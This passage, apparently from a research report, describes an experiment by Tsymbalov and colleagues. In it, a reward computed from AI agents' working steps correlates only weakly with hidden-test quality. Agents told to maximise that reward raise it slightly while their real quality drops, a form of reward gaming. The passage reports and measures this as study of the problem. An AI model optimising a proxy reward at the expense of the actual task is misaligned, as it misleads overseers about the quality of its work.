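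A correlation of 0.296 is weak, particularly for a reward that includes measured performance. When the reward was based only on an agent's working steps, without the final submission and its hidden-test score, the average correlation within tasks was only 0.176 across 3,360 runs. Such a reward can give an agent a rough idea of whether it is making progress, but it can't replace the hidden test.

In two versions of the experiment, Tsymbalov and colleagues told agents to maximise the reward and compared them with agents that had the same freedom to plan their work but no such instruction. When they later recalculated the reward with the weights for performance and code checks swapped, the instruction had raised the reward from the working steps by 0.021 in one version and 0.026 in the other. Quality on the hidden test fell by 0.050 and 0.039, on a scale where 0 matches a trivial solution and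 1 matches a strong reference model. No training took place, so these small differences came from the prompt alone.
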